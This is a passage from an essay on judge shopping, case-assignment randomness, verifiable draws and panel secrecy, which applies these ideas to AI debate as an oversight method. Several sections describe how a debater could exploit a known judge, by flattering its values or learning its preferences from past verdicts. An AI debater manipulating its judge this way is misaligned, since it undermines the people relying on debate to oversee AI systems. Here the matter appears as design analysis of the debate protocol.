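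The Klermans recommend drawing judges at random from the whole country for cases of national importance. In the earlier notation, *P<sub>d</sub>* would then be the same for every courthouse in the United States, so a plaintiff would gain nothing at the trial stage by choosing one. Of these remedies, only this one ends both judge shopping and forum shopping for trial judges without sending all the cases to a single court. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) argues that partial reforms probably won't stop judge shopping, and suggests instead giving both sides some say in who the judge is.

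A plaintiff in El Paso might draw a judge in Maine, but the inconvenience would often be tolerable. Challenges to federal rules depend mostly on legal argument and the agency's written record, so few witnesses would have to travel and local knowledge would seldom matter. Deciding which cases are of national importance would be harder. Each side would argue for the label that gave it better odds, and a plaintiff who needed an order by the end of the week could spend those days arguing about the label.

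Somebody would also have to decide which court hears the appeal. If that depends on where the plaintiff filed, plaintiffs who file in Texas would still get the Fifth Circuit and those who file in Massachusetts the First. If it depends on where the judge sits, a single random draw would determine both the trial judge and the appeals court.

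## How do parties get round a random draw, and how can the draw be checked?

A random draw prevents judge shopping only if the parties must accept the result. Suppose a court has four judges with equal shares of the cases, and a plaintiff would win before them with probability 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. A plaintiff who can choose the judge wins 90% of the time. With one random draw, the chance of winning is the average, 50%, so the selection gain is 40 percentage points. Plaintiffs can recover some of that gain through a redraw, a second or later draw that a party brings about because it disliked the earlier result.

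Two draws have 16 equally likely results. In seven of them the 0.9 judge comes up at least once. In five the better of the two is the 0.5 judge, in three it is the 0.4 judge, and in one the 0.2 judge comes up twice. A plaintiff who files two copies of a suit and drops the one with the worse judge therefore wins with probability

(7 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2) / 16 ≈ 0.64.

Three copies raise this to about 0.72. A plaintiff who must give up one judge before seeing the next does a little worse. That plaintiff does best to keep any judge who is at least as good as the one they can expect to get from the remaining draws.

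| Draws allowed | Chance of winning if the plaintiff keeps the best judge drawn | Chance if the plaintiff must give up each judge before the next draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 72% | 68% |
| 4 | 77% | 73% |
| No limit | 90% | 90% |

If redraws are free and unlimited, the plaintiff keeps drawing until the best judge comes up, which takes four draws on average. The random draw then only causes some delay.

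A court can discourage redraws by attaching a penalty to each one. Compared with the 0.2 judge, a new draw adds 70, 30, 20 or 0 percentage points, an average of 30, so a plaintiff with that judge will keep redrawing unless the penalty is equivalent to 30 points. For a plaintiff with the 0.5 judge, a penalty of 10 points is enough, because only one judge in four is better, by 40 points.

### Dropping defendants and suing them again

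Brand owners in Chicago have found an easy way to get another judge. In a "Schedule A" case, the owner sues dozens or even hundreds of online sellers at once, names them in a list attached to the complaint, and asks the court to freeze their assets before the sellers know about the suit. The law professor Sarah Fackrell reports in *Judge Shopping & Schedule A* that some plaintiffs who draw a judge they dislike immediately amend the complaint to drop all the defendants but one, then file a new case against the rest. The court draws a new judge for that case, and some plaintiffs repeat the process until they get one of the judges they want.

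She calls this "defendant pinching", after a roulette cheat in which a player takes chips off the table after seeing where the ball will land. The plaintiff leaves one defendant with the unwelcome judge and puts the claims against the others into a new random draw.

Chicago's judges differ enough to make this worthwhile. Goldman's *Greer Burns Law Firm Sanctioned for “Willfully Abusive” and “Egregious” SAD Scheme* reports that some still let a plaintiff sue dozens or hundreds of seemingly unrelated sellers together, while others make it practically impossible. Fackrell's *Amending Schedule A* adds that more judges now require a larger bond before freezing a seller's assets.

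Some plaintiffs say they drop defendants to comply with the judge's view on joinder, the rules about who may be sued together. That would be a good explanation if they then sued the sellers separately, but filing a new suit against the whole group suggests they are looking for a judge who takes a different view. Fackrell doesn't rely on motive, because whatever the plaintiffs intend, most of the claims predictably move from sceptical judges to more accommodating ones.

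In January 2026, Judge Blakey dismissed such a suit by Marshall Amplification. By his account, the company had already conceded three times, before two other judges, that it couldn't properly sue these defendants together. He wrote that if the company believed it could, it should have argued the point before one of those judges and appealed if it lost. He dismissed the case "with prejudice", so the company can't bring the same claims again. Goldman thinks this response is far too weak, and wants judges to report lawyers to the state bar whenever they find a wilful abuse of the judicial process.

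The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a plaintiff who has drawn the 0.2 judge redraws once, and with probability *q* the new judge finds out and dismisses the case with prejudice. The plaintiff then wins with probability 0.5 × (1 − *q*), which is better than 0.2 as long as *q* is below 60%. In practice *q* is probably well below that, because the sellers rarely appear in court to mention the earlier suit and much of the paperwork is sealed.

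Sealing also makes a newer variant hard to follow. Fackrell reports that some plaintiffs now cut the case down to one defendant, wait, and then drop that one too. She expects they sue the defendants again somewhere, but can't confirm it.

The simplest way to stop plaintiffs from refiling to get a different judge is to send refiled claims back to the judge first assigned to them. This keeps the original draw, so the plaintiff gains nothing by refiling, and nobody has to prove why it dropped the defendants. The 30-day safeguard in the 2024 guidance instead calls for a new draw from a larger pool. Sending claims back would slow down honest plaintiffs who split one suit against 100 sellers into 100 suits, because all the suits would wait for the same judge. Someone also has to notice that the defendants are the same, which is harder when they are semi-anonymous online shops.

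Alternatively, all the judges of a court could agree on one standard for joinder. The plaintiff's chances would then vary less from judge to judge, so the plaintiff would gain less from a redraw. But judges would have to give up their own view of a disputed legal question.

In an AI debate, a developer could withdraw a question after seeing which judge was drawn, reword one clause and resubmit it within seconds. A rule against redraws would therefore need a test for whether two questions are the same in substance.

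### Dismissing a case and filing a new one

A plaintiff can also drop the whole case and refile it. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure generally allow a plaintiff to drop a case without the court's permission until the defendant files an answer. A second such dismissal of the same claim counts as a loss, so the plaintiff gets one redraw without penalty. In the four-judge example, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%.

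In Alabama, judges treated such a redraw as misconduct. Lawyers had sued in 2022 to block a state law that made it a felony to provide certain medical treatments to transgender minors. 1819 News' *Three attorneys appealed sanctions last week by U.S. District Judge Liles Burke* quotes Burke's finding that the lead attorneys tried to avoid their assigned judge by dismissing one case and filing another, with different plaintiffs, in a neighbouring district. The new case also went to Burke. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge sanctions 3 LGBTQ rights lawyers*, he granted the emergency injunction they wanted and later remarked that their fears of prejudice had been "for naught".

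The inquiry into the lawyers went on much longer. ABA Journal's *Lawyers representing transgender plaintiffs face possible sanctions for alleged 'judge shopping'* describes an October 2023 report that made findings against 11 of 39 lawyers. Burke unsealed it in March 2024 and ordered the 11 to explain why he should not sanction them. In February 2025 he sanctioned three of them, publicly reprimanding the two lead attorneys, Melody Eagan and Jeffrey Doss. The third was Carl Charles of the rights group Lambda Legal, who had not been on the team that filed the second suit. Burke also referred Charles for criminal investigation.

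A grand jury indicted Charles that August. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Indicted for False Statement in Judge Shopping Probe* (2025), he was charged with making a false statement under oath, not with judge shopping itself. Prosecutors alleged that he had falsely denied calling any judge's chambers on the day the suit was filed. He pleaded not guilty. Reuters' *LBGTQ rights lawyer indicted for lying during Alabama 'judge shopping' inquiry* (2025) called the case a rare instance of criminal charges related to such conduct.

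The criminal case is over. In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Judge-Shopping Indictment in Alabama Dropped in Sealed Order* (2026) reported the dismissal of the indictment. Arnold's *Ala. Judge Shopping Case Dismissed, But Docs Sealed For Year* (2026) added that the related motion would stay sealed for a year, so the public doesn't know the reason. In the separate sanctions case, all three lawyers appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the regional appeals court. In October 2025, Boysen's *Judge Dings Law Profs In Judge-Shopping Sanctions Case* (2025) reported that the appeal was still pending and that Burke had rejected claims that he lacked jurisdiction.

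The lawyers say they broke no rule, according to Law Dork's *Alabama federal judges forced LGBTQ advocates into a long, secretive "inquiry"*, which also reports that Burke threatened several of them with jail over a document they considered privileged. Legal experts quoted in Law360's *Experts Warn Of 'Slippery Slope' In Judge Shopping Sanctions* thought the sanctions were unusually harsh and feared they would deter lawyers from bringing similar cases.

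A plaintiff's right to drop a case early strongly supports the lawyers, though it doesn't settle whether they may use that right to change judges. Finding out why they dropped the case took almost three years and involved 39 lawyers. Sending the new case to Judge Burke had already removed any benefit they could have hoped for. A rule that does this automatically seems far better than punishing lawyers for their motives, at least where nobody has lied to the court.

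Such a rule has a drawback when the plaintiffs are different, because a family that files its own suit with its own lawyers would get a judge whom somebody else drew. If the rule covered every challenge to the same law, the first plaintiff to file would draw the judge for everyone. If it covered only suits by the same plaintiffs, lawyers could avoid it by finding new clients. Also covering suits by the same lawyers would be a reasonable compromise, although lawyers could then ask colleagues to file.

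### Calling a case related

Courts often send a new case to the judge who is already handling a closely related case. This saves a second judge from learning the same facts and makes contradictory rulings less likely. It also bypasses the draw, so parties have a reason to claim or hide a connection depending on whether they want that judge.

Patent suits kept going to Judge Alan Albright long after Waco's random draw began, because they were related to cases he already had. In principle, a plaintiff could also create such a connection on purpose. If each of 12 judges is equally likely to be drawn, filing eight cheap suits gives a plaintiff a 50% chance that at least one goes to the judge it wants. It could then file the important suit as related to that one and abandon the other seven.

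*SAD Scheme Lawyers Sanctioned for Judge-Shopping* (Goldman, 2025) recounts *Dongguan Deego*, in which a company hid the connection between its lawsuits. The company sued a group of online sellers for patent infringement in Chicago. When Judge Tharp asked why it had sued them together, it dropped all but one seller. Tharp ordered it to state on the cover sheet of any new suit against the others that the suit was related to his case. The company then sued ten of them in western Pennsylvania without disclosing the connection. The judge there granted a temporary restraining order without hearing from the sellers, but sent the claims back to Chicago once the sellers appeared.

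The company's lawyers told Tharp that they had gone to Pennsylvania because the court there had a favourable approach to joinder. He dismissed the claims with prejudice and decided to award legal fees, which Goldman expected to reach tens of thousands of dollars. Tharp reasoned that such violations are hard to detect when defendants rarely appear, so the penalty has to be larger, which fits the calculation about *q*. *Court “Sanctions” SAD Scheme Judge Shopping* (Goldman, 2025) discusses *Crimpit*, another Schedule A case, in which a federal court in southern Florida dealt with judge shopping in September 2025.

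The usual counter-rule requires parties to disclose connected cases and has the court decide whether the connection is close enough. In the Western District of Texas, the judge with the older patent case decides, and that may be the judge the party is trying to get. It would be safer for a third judge to decide, using a narrow test such as whether both suits concern the same patent or the same accident.

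A narrow test burdens honest parties whose cases are more loosely connected. They may have to explain the same technology to two judges and could end up with incompatible rulings. A broad test avoids this but makes it easier to bypass the draw.

### Hiring a lawyer who forces the judge out

A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 455, requires a judge to step aside if a close relative is acting as a lawyer in the case. A party that dislikes its judge could therefore hire the judge's nephew as its lawyer, and the clerk would then have to draw a replacement judge.

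Defendants can use this method too, whereas only a plaintiff can dismiss and refile. In the four-judge example, suppose one side can force out the first judge drawn, and the clerk then draws again from the other three. The plaintiff's chance of winning rises from 50% to 63% if only the plaintiff can do this, and falls to 37% if only the defendant can.

Courts can respond by removing the lawyer instead of the judge. In *McCuin v. Texas Power & Light* (1983), the Fifth Circuit held that a party may not choose a lawyer solely or primarily to disqualify the judge. But a court again has to decide what the party's motive was, and a client with a good reason for its choice, such as the lawyer's experience in a specialised field, may lose that lawyer mid-case.

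A simpler test is whether the lawyer joined before or after the draw. If the parties name their lawyers before the draw, the clerk can leave out any judge with a conflict. A lawyer who joins later and creates a conflict would have to withdraw unless the client could show a real need. This rule is still hard on a client whose first lawyer falls ill, but it affects fewer people. AI debate would face the same problem if a rule barred judge models from the same developer as a debater. A party could then remove an unwelcome judge by switching to a debater from the judge's developer after the draw.

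### Are the draws random?

None of these counter-rules helps if the court's own draw isn't random. Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, tested whether the twelve regional appeals courts randomly assign judges to the three-judge panels that hear oral argument. They collected court calendars for the five years from September 2008, covering 10,364 panels. For each court and year, they simulated the same number of random panels, weighting each judge by their actual share of that year's panels. They repeated the simulation 100,000 times and compared the real and simulated panels by the number of Republican appointees on each panel.

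The comparison uses a chi-squared statistic,

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*,

where *O* is the actual number of panels with zero, one, two or three Republican appointees, and *E* is the average number in the simulations. The larger the total, the less likely it is that chance alone explains the difference.

The D.C., Second, Eighth and Ninth Circuits had totals that a random draw would produce less than 10% of the time. The Ninth was furthest from chance (p < 0.01), with 505 panels that had no Republican appointees, against 442 expected, and 900 that had exactly one, against 999 expected. The Second Circuit instead had fewer panels than expected made up entirely of one party's appointees. If all twelve courts drew their panels at random, the chance of four or more having totals below that 10% threshold would be less than 3%.

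An earlier draft had made stronger claims from 144 tests, twelve for each court. Corrigan-Gibbs and Winstein (2014), in *Some of the math in the November 8, 2014 draft*, pointed out that a court that assigned judges purely at random could have about a 72% chance of failing at least one of twelve independent tests. On average, more than eight of the twelve courts would then look suspicious, and the draft had found only seven. They also objected that the draft counted three judges who sat together for several days after a single draw as several panels. Counting one draw several times exaggerates any departure from randomness.

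The published article uses one test per court, which answers the first objection. To answer the second, Chilton and Levy reran the analysis without panels whose three judges had already sat together within the previous seven days, which left 6,675 panels. Only the Second and Ninth Circuits still looked non-random, and the results for all twelve courts together were consistent with chance (p = 0.36).

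Chilton and Levy reply, fairly, that dropping the repeats can hide real nonrandomness, since a court may also choose which judges sit together longest. They add that two courts in twelve would reach p-values of 0.03 or lower by chance less than 5% of the time, but this is less convincing because they chose the 0.03 threshold after seeing the results. The evidence is strongest for the Ninth Circuit, which stands out under both ways of counting.

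Even there, ordinary scheduling could make panels non-random without anyone rigging the draw. Court staff spread out each judge's sittings, work around holidays and accommodate senior judges. If a court allows only one senior judge on each panel, and most of its senior judges are Republican appointees, the rule will change the political mix of its panels. Levy's *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* argues that there can be valid reasons to depart from a random draw. She interviewed 35 judges and senior administrators in five of these courts, and SoCal Appellate's *Are panels really random?* (2017) quotes her conclusion that strictly random selection "is a myth".

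Deliberate manipulation has happened, though. According to Wiggin and Dana's *How fair are appellate panel selections*, scholars have shown that Elbert Tuttle, the Fifth Circuit's chief judge in the 1960s, arranged panels so that each had at least two liberal judges, to make sure the court carried out the Supreme Court's desegregation rulings. Many people would now sympathise with his aim, but another chief judge could have used the same power to obstruct those rulings.

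### Poland's case-assignment algorithm

In Poland the dispute was about a computer program that outsiders could not inspect. Since January 2018, the Ministry of Justice has used the program, known by its Polish initials SLPS, to assign cases to judges in the ordinary courts. Some judges complained of getting far more cases than their colleagues, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *Access to government algorithms in Poland*. The media also reported that the program had picked the same judge more than once in several politically sensitive trials of the same person.

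A transparency group asked for the algorithm, and the ministry refused. One court sided with the ministry. It said that outsiders might use the information to interfere with draws, and that official auditors should do the checking (Sieć Obywatelska, *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm*). The risk of interference is a weak reason to keep the algorithm secret, because knowing how a fair lottery works doesn't help anyone predict the result. It would be a good reason to keep the random numbers secret until after the draw.

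The group won on appeal after about four years. Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) reports the Supreme Administrative Court's ruling that a step-by-step description of the algorithm is public information. The ministry then published 46 pages. DELab's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* notes that the ruling left the limits of the right of access somewhat unclear.

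Jan Żankowski, an engineer who reviewed the 46 pages for the foundation, found them clear enough to write a program from, but they didn't give him enough reason to trust the system. The ministry's computer might run different code, or somebody might repeat a draw until it gave the judge they wanted. It is also unclear from the document who operates the "Exclude from the draw" control. He wanted the ministry to publish the list of judges and their shares, and to take its random numbers from a public source such as that day's lottery results or stock prices.

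The debate has since moved from the software to how many of a panel's judges it should choose. In October 2025 the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, said that judges had nicknamed the system "ziobrolotek", a pun on the former minister Zbigniew Ziobro and the Polish lottery. Citing IT specialists, he claimed that one person in the ministry had been able to decide who got which case. 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025) reports that under his plan the system would still draw the rapporteur, the judge who leads the work on a case, but the head of the court department would choose the other two judges under a set procedure. The headline of Brussels Signal's *Polish government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025) therefore overstates the change.

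Even so, the two chosen judges are a majority of the panel. If the procedure leaves the department head any discretion, one person in each court would choose those judges, replacing a draw that one person in the ministry could allegedly control.

A fixed rule for assigning judges would leave courts no discretion if they followed it. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal was supposed to assign judges in alphabetical order, but *Some insights on using alphabetical rule to assign judges to cases* found that it rarely followed the rule fully between 2011 and 2014. Such departures can be detected because anyone can check the assignments against an alphabetical list. But litigants can also see which judge is next, and may time their filing to get the judge they want.

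### Auditing the results

Outsiders can test a lottery by counting who gets the cases, even if they can't see how it works. Suppose a judge is due 25% of a court's 200 cases. The expected number is 50, and the standard deviation, which measures how far chance usually moves the total, is

√(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1.

A total of 56 is unremarkable, but the court should have to explain a total of 70. That is more than three standard deviations above the expected total, and a fair draw would produce 70 or more only about one time in a thousand.

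There may well be an innocent explanation, such as the judge receiving related cases or a colleague being ill for two months. The auditor also needs the right expected number, which in a court like Dallas depends on the kind of case because each judge's share does.

Checking many judges makes false alarms more likely, as it did in the tests that Corrigan-Gibbs and Winstein criticised. An auditor who checks one such judge in each of 100 honest courts has about a 10% chance of finding at least one with 70 or more cases. The Polish reports about repeated judges have the same problem. In a court of ten equally likely judges, a person with three separate trials has a 1% chance of getting the same judge each time. That looks suspicious when it happens to one person, but among several hundred such people it should happen to a few by chance.

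Totals are also a poor way to catch someone who rigs only the important cases. If a clerk steered five of the 200 cases to the judge, the expected total would rise from 50 to about 54, well within the normal range. Looking only at politically sensitive cases would help. If there were ten of them and this judge received eight, the odds against that happening by chance would be more than 2,000 to 1. But the auditor has to decide which cases count as sensitive before seeing who got them, because afterwards it is easy to choose ten that make any judge look favoured.

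### Committing to a secret seed

A court can let outsiders verify each draw by committing in advance to a secret number, called a seed. The method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to a long random text, or find a second text with the same code. The court would proceed as follows.

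1. At the start of the month, it publishes the list of judges, a range of numbers for each judge, and the hash of a long random seed. It keeps the seed secret.
2. When a case arrives, the clerk gives it the next number in an unbroken sequence, hashes the seed together with that number, and converts the result into a number from 1 to 100. If four judges have 25 numbers each, a result of 63 sends the case to the third judge.
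3. At the end of the month, the court publishes the seed. Anyone can hash it, compare the result with the code published earlier, and recalculate every assignment.

The clerk can't keep redrawing until a preferred judge comes up, because a different seed wouldn't match the published code. Litigants can't predict their judge as long as the seed stays secret. Because the case numbers have no gaps, anyone can see if a plaintiff drops, say, case 41 and files a suspiciously similar case 42.

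The commitment doesn't prove that the court picked its seed at random. A clerk who knows that an important case will be number 40 can privately try seeds until one sends the case to the judge the clerk wants, which takes four attempts on average if four judges are equally likely to be drawn. Fixing five cases takes about a thousand attempts, which a computer can do in less than a second. The court can prevent this by combining its seed with a public number that nobody knows when it publishes the hash, such as the next lottery result, much as Żankowski proposed.

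Leaks are harder to rule out. Somebody who knows the seed could tell a friend which case number will go to a favourable judge, and the friend could wait to file until that number is next. The court could split the seed among several people, so that nobody could leak it without the others' help. Or it could use a lottery result announced after the case arrives, which requires no secret, but then a plaintiff who needs an order within the hour would have to wait for the result.

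The court might also refuse to reveal the seed or claim to have lost it. If the rules then required a new draw, the court could get one this way. An outside body should therefore hold a copy of the seed.

Finally, the calculation proves only that the clerk followed the published list of judges. It doesn't show that the right judges were on the list, or that the others were left out for good reasons. In a single-judge division like Amarillo, every draw would pass the check even though every case would go to the same judge.

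## Should the parties know who will judge, or have a say in it?

A court that draws its judges fairly still has to decide when to tell the parties who their judge is. In Dallas the parties learn the name soon after the plaintiff files. The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court, also chooses neutrally, by rotating the judges who decide written motions, but it does not disclose their names in advance (D.C. Circuit handbook, 2025). A government could also pick a judge by hand and keep the name secret. Random assignment reduces the selection gain, and secrecy reduces the tailoring gain, which is what a party gains by fitting its arguments to a judge it knows.

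### The value of knowing the listener

Suppose a party can choose among several arguments. Let *s(a, j)* be the chance that argument *a* persuades judge *j*, and let *w<sub>j</sub>* be the chance of drawing that judge. If the party knows the judge, it uses the best argument for that judge. If it doesn't, it has to pick one argument for whoever turns up. The tailoring gain is the difference:

*T* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>* max<sub>a</sub> *s(a, j)* − max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>* *s(a, j)*.

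*T* is never negative as long as the other side's arguments stay the same, because a party that knows the judge's name can still use the argument that does best on average across all the judges. *T* is zero if the same argument is best for every judge, as in the debate about counting primes.

Eve's résumé is a case where it isn't zero. Suppose there are two equally likely judges, one who values loyalty and one who values ambition. A debater who wants Eve to get an interview can stress her three years in one job, stress her most ambitious project, or give a plain account of her work.

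| Argument | Judge who values loyalty | Judge who values ambition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Ambition | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Plain account | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A debater who doesn't know who the judge will be should give the plain account, which succeeds 60% of the time. If the debater does know, flattering the judge's values is the better strategy and succeeds 80% of the time, so tailoring the argument to the judge adds 20 percentage points.

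The same numbers could describe an honest expert explaining a drug trial, which weakens the case for hiding the judge. One judge is a statistician and the other is a nurse. A statistical explanation convinces the statistician with probability 0.8 and the nurse with probability 0.2, a clinical explanation does the reverse, and a general one convinces each with probability 0.6. Hiding the judge also lowers this expert's chance of convincing the judge from 0.8 to 0.6, although explaining a trial in terms the listener understands isn't manipulation.

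So what matters for accuracy is which side loses more. Suppose the honest side's case has strength *h*, the misleading side's has strength *m*, and the judge picks the honest side with probability ½ + (*h* − *m*)/2. If hiding the judge lowers *h* by *T<sub>h</sub>* and *m* by *T<sub>m</sub>*, accuracy changes by (*T<sub>m</sub>* − *T<sub>h</sub>*)/2. Some invented figures:

| What the two sides know | *h* | *m* | Honest side wins |
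|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the judge | 0.9 | 0.8 | 55% |
| Neither knows, and the misleading side loses more | 0.8 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Neither knows, and the honest side loses more | 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% |

Concealment therefore helps accuracy only if it hurts the misleading side more than the honest one. There is some reason to expect this, because a misleading argument depends on what a particular judge will overlook or would like to hear, while the facts behind an honest argument are the same for every judge. But AI debate is meant to help judges who know far less than the debaters, and an honest debater may badly need to know what its judge already understands. We can't tell from the algebra which effect is larger.

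### When appeals courts name their judges

Federal appeals courts differ a good deal in when they announce a case's three-judge panel. The law firm Carlton Fields' *Prepping for the Panel (Or Not)* lists their practices.

| When the court names the panel | Courts |
|---|---|
| About a month ahead | Eighth and D.C. Circuits |
| Two to three weeks ahead | Third, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits |
| About a week ahead | First, Second, Fifth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits |
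| Not in advance | Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits |

The last row has been stable for a long time. Trial Ad Notes' *Who's Hearing Your Appeal?* named the same three courts in 2006. The Fourth Circuit's *Oral Argument Calendar* lists courtrooms, starting times and the order of cases six weeks ahead, but the court doesn't name the judges until the morning of argument.

Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit has defended this practice because he wants lawyers to prepare "to face the circuit as a whole", according to *Random Assignment of Judges at the Court of Appeals*, a two-part post on the legal blog The Race to the Bottom. He also admitted that many lawyers still appeal to a judge's own past opinions once they see who is on the bench, and that the judges have to remind them that an opinion represents the court's view.

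Whether the parties learn the judges' names before or after they write their briefs matters more than how many days' notice they get. The D.C. Circuit used to name its panel when it scheduled the argument, before the briefs were due. It now posts the names about 30 days before argument. Because it typically hears argument at least 45 days after the last brief, the parties usually learn who will judge them about two weeks or more after they finish writing. They can still adapt their oral argument to the panel, but they have to write briefs that would work for any panel.

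In the post on The Race to the Bottom, law professor J. Robert Brown Jr. argues that the case for secrecy is weak. Most of a brief has to persuade the whole panel anyway, and a lawyer who writes for three particular judges takes a risk, because one of them may drop out. If early notice did lead a panel to an eccentric ruling, the full court could rehear the case. His argument suggests that lawyers gain little by tailoring briefs to particular appeals judges. But appeals judges work from a fixed record and have to give reasons that other judges will read, so the gain may be larger where judges don't have those constraints.

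Brown's better argument is about changes to the panel. A court may assign a case to three judges months ahead, and then one of them falls ill or discovers a conflict of interest. Depending on the court, the departing judge, the chief judge or an administrator finds a replacement, and may already know which cases the panel will hear. If the parties never learned the original names, they can't notice the change. Brown argues that nobody outside the court could tell if it abused this process, though he doesn't claim that courts do. He proposes naming the panel before argument and listing any changes since the court first assigned the case.

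The committed seed described earlier would also deal with this problem, because anyone could later check whether the judge who sat was the one originally drawn.

Another solution is to draw the judge late, so there is no name to leak or swap. *Trial by Preview* (Huang, 2013) describes state courts where several judges handle the early stages of a case and the court assigns the trial judge only when it schedules the trial. Some of the busiest courts in New York waited until the lawyers had picked the jury. Louisiana's Supreme Court recommended a later random draw expressly to stop what it called a "judge-shopping game".

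The drawback is that no judge follows the case from start to finish. When one Minnesota county gave each case to a single judge throughout, its judges were better informed and resolved cases earlier. Lack of continuity is a serious problem in a lawsuit that lasts two years, but it would hardly matter in an AI debate, where the judge can read the whole exchange at the end.

### Who gains from short notice

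Critics of secrecy and critics of early announcement both say they are protecting newcomers. One reason Trial Ad Notes gives for early notice is that it helps lawyers who rarely appear in a court catch up with those who appear there often. An advocate on the way to the Fourth Circuit wondered in *Reflecting on Secrecy in 4th Circuit Panel Composition* (2013) whether hiding the panel until 8:30 on the morning of argument favours the regulars. Huang fears that early announcement will favour the regulars, because they know better what to expect from each judge.

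These views are easier to reconcile if we consider how each lawyer can use the judges' names. A regular who learns the panel at 8:30 on the day of argument can adjust immediately, while a newcomer has no time to read the judges' opinions. With a month's notice, the newcomer can read them, though probably not learn everything the regular knows. If the court revealed the names only with its decision, neither lawyer could tailor an argument to the panel. So a same-day announcement may give regulars their largest advantage over newcomers, even though it gives everyone less time to prepare.

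The honest side can win less often when only the misleading side knows the judge than when both sides know or neither does. In the second row of the table on accuracy, hiding the judge from both sides lowers the honest side's strength to 0.8 and the misleading side's to 0.6. If only the misleading side knows the judge, both have a strength of 0.8 and the honest side wins 50% of the time. An AI debater that could look up a judge's past verdicts in seconds would benefit from even a minute's notice, so the court practice of announcing judges' names on the morning of argument would do little to stop it from using that information.

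### Bargaining once the judge is known

Announcing the judges early may also encourage parties to settle. The D.C. Circuit's chief judge, Harry Edwards, wrote in a 1998 letter that his court named panels early mainly for the parties' convenience. But the judges had also realized that some parties might settle to avoid a particular panel, and they were happy to have fewer cases. Edwards called it a "false assumption" that the panel's names help to predict the result. The Race to the Bottom adds that Edwards and his colleagues didn't know whether early notice led to more settlements.

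Jordan (2007), in *Early Panel Announcement, Settlement and Adjudication*, later studied this policy. He found signs that it was working as intended but concluded that the effect was "far from dramatic". He attributes the limited effect partly to what the parties can learn from the judges' names and partly to how they respond.

The number of settlements may be the wrong measure, though, because naming the judge can also change how much the parties settle for. Suppose a plaintiff claims $1 million, and one of two equally likely judges would award it with probability 0.8, the other with probability 0.2. Before the parties know the judge, the claim is worth $500,000 on average. Once they know, it is worth $800,000 or $200,000. If each side would spend $50,000 to continue, settling makes sense in all three situations. Naming the judge produces no additional settlements, but the parties would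 settle for about $600,000 more under one judge than under the other.

Huang describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and idiosyncrasy, where idiosyncrasy means ordinary variation between judges, not eccentric views. The parties can forecast the verdict better, but their forecast partly reflects one judge's outlook. He also points out that parties who can guess their judge's reaction may settle sooner, before the rest of the facts have come out. He therefore doesn't find it reassuring that most cases settle anyway.

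Huang also has some evidence that knowing the judge changes how parties bargain. A federal rule required both sides to disclose their trial evidence shortly before trial, and in December 2000 the trial courts that had opted out of it had to adopt it. When they disclose it, the parties know who will weigh the evidence if a judge will decide the case, but not if a jury will, because the jurors haven't been chosen yet. Huang expected the parties to learn more from the new disclosures in cases without a jury, and trials before a judge to fall relative to jury trials as a result.

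The ratio of judges' verdicts to jury verdicts fell in the California and New England courts that had to adopt the rule, but stayed level or rose slightly in neighbouring courts that already had it. Most of the identifiable change came from fewer trials before a judge, and the estimates for jury trials were too imprecise to be useful. The New England courts were also small, and cases without a jury differ from jury cases in many other ways. These results moderately support the idea that evidence is worth more to a party that knows its audience, but they don't measure how much a party gains by tailoring its case to that audience.

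AI debaters don't negotiate over money, but they may be able to choose which answer to defend. In the holiday debate, if a debater learns before its opening answer that the judge likes snow, it can propose Alaska. If it learns this after proposing Bali, it can change its arguments but not its answer. Naming a judge before the opening answers can therefore distort a debate more than naming the same judge afterwards.

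### The faceless judges of Peru and Colombia

In the 1990s Peru and Colombia hid their judges' identities for a different reason, which was to keep the judges alive. Peru, at war with the Shining Path guerrillas, tried people accused of terrorism and treason before "faceless" judges whose names it never told the defendants. Colombia also used anonymous judges, after drug traffickers murdered members of its judiciary. Their safety also matters for fairness, because a judge who expects to be killed for a verdict can hardly be impartial.

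The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of Castillo Petruzzi et al. v. Peru* (1999) concerned four Chileans whom anonymous military judges had convicted of treason. The court objected that defendants who don't know who their judges are can't assess the judges' competence. Such defendants also can't find out whether a judge has a personal grudge against them, or challenge the judge.

According to its later order on Peru's compliance, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Peru had violated Article 8(1) of the American Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. The finding doesn't rest on the judges' anonymity alone, since Peru had also tried civilians in military courts.

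The objection applies much less to a court that hides the judges' names only temporarily. The D.C. Circuit does not reveal in advance who will decide a motion, but the order normally shows the judges' names, and the losing party can ask the same judges or the full court to reconsider. The court seldom agrees, so the protection is modest, but a defendant before a faceless judge lacks it.

A court can also check for conflicts of interest without telling anyone whom it has drawn. Parties in the D.C. Circuit file a list of everyone involved in the case, so the clerk can identify, before the briefs come in, any judges who would have to step aside. The scheduling program then excludes them. To catch conflicts that only the parties know about, the court could also publish the whole pool and let the parties object to any judge in it before the draw. They would have to investigate ten or fifteen people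 instead of one, but they wouldn't learn who will hear the case.

The best reason to keep a judge's identity permanently secret is to protect the judge from assassination, which isn't a concern for an AI. But if the judge were named after every verdict, a debater could learn each judge's preferences over hundreds of debates and exploit them whenever it knew or guessed who would judge next.

### One strike each

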